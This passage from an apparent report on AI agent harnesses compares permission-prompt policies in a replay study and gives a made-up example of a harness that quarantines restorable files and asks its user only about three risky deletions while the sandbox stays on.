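Grading actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 attack-free recorded runs under a policy that asked about actions graded R2 or above. The policy produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule that separated reading from writing. Saving copies of eligible files removed only one prompt. The runs recorded a single older model doing benchmark office and customer-service tasks, and very few of its actions qualified for a copy, so a coding session full of deletions could give quite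 different results.

A harness can reduce prompts more directly by requiring confirmation that it can restore a file before it acts without asking. In a made-up example, an agent requests 60 deletions in a session. The provenance record and identity check clear 45 unchanged scratch files, and the harness moves 12 older files, which Ana's request covers, into quarantine. It asks her only about the remaining three, which it can't copy or her request doesn't clearly include. With three prompts, the harness can name the files at risk, and Ana has a reasonable chance of reading each prompt. The sandbox should stay on throughout, because a deletion that the harness fails to recognise won't produce a prompt.
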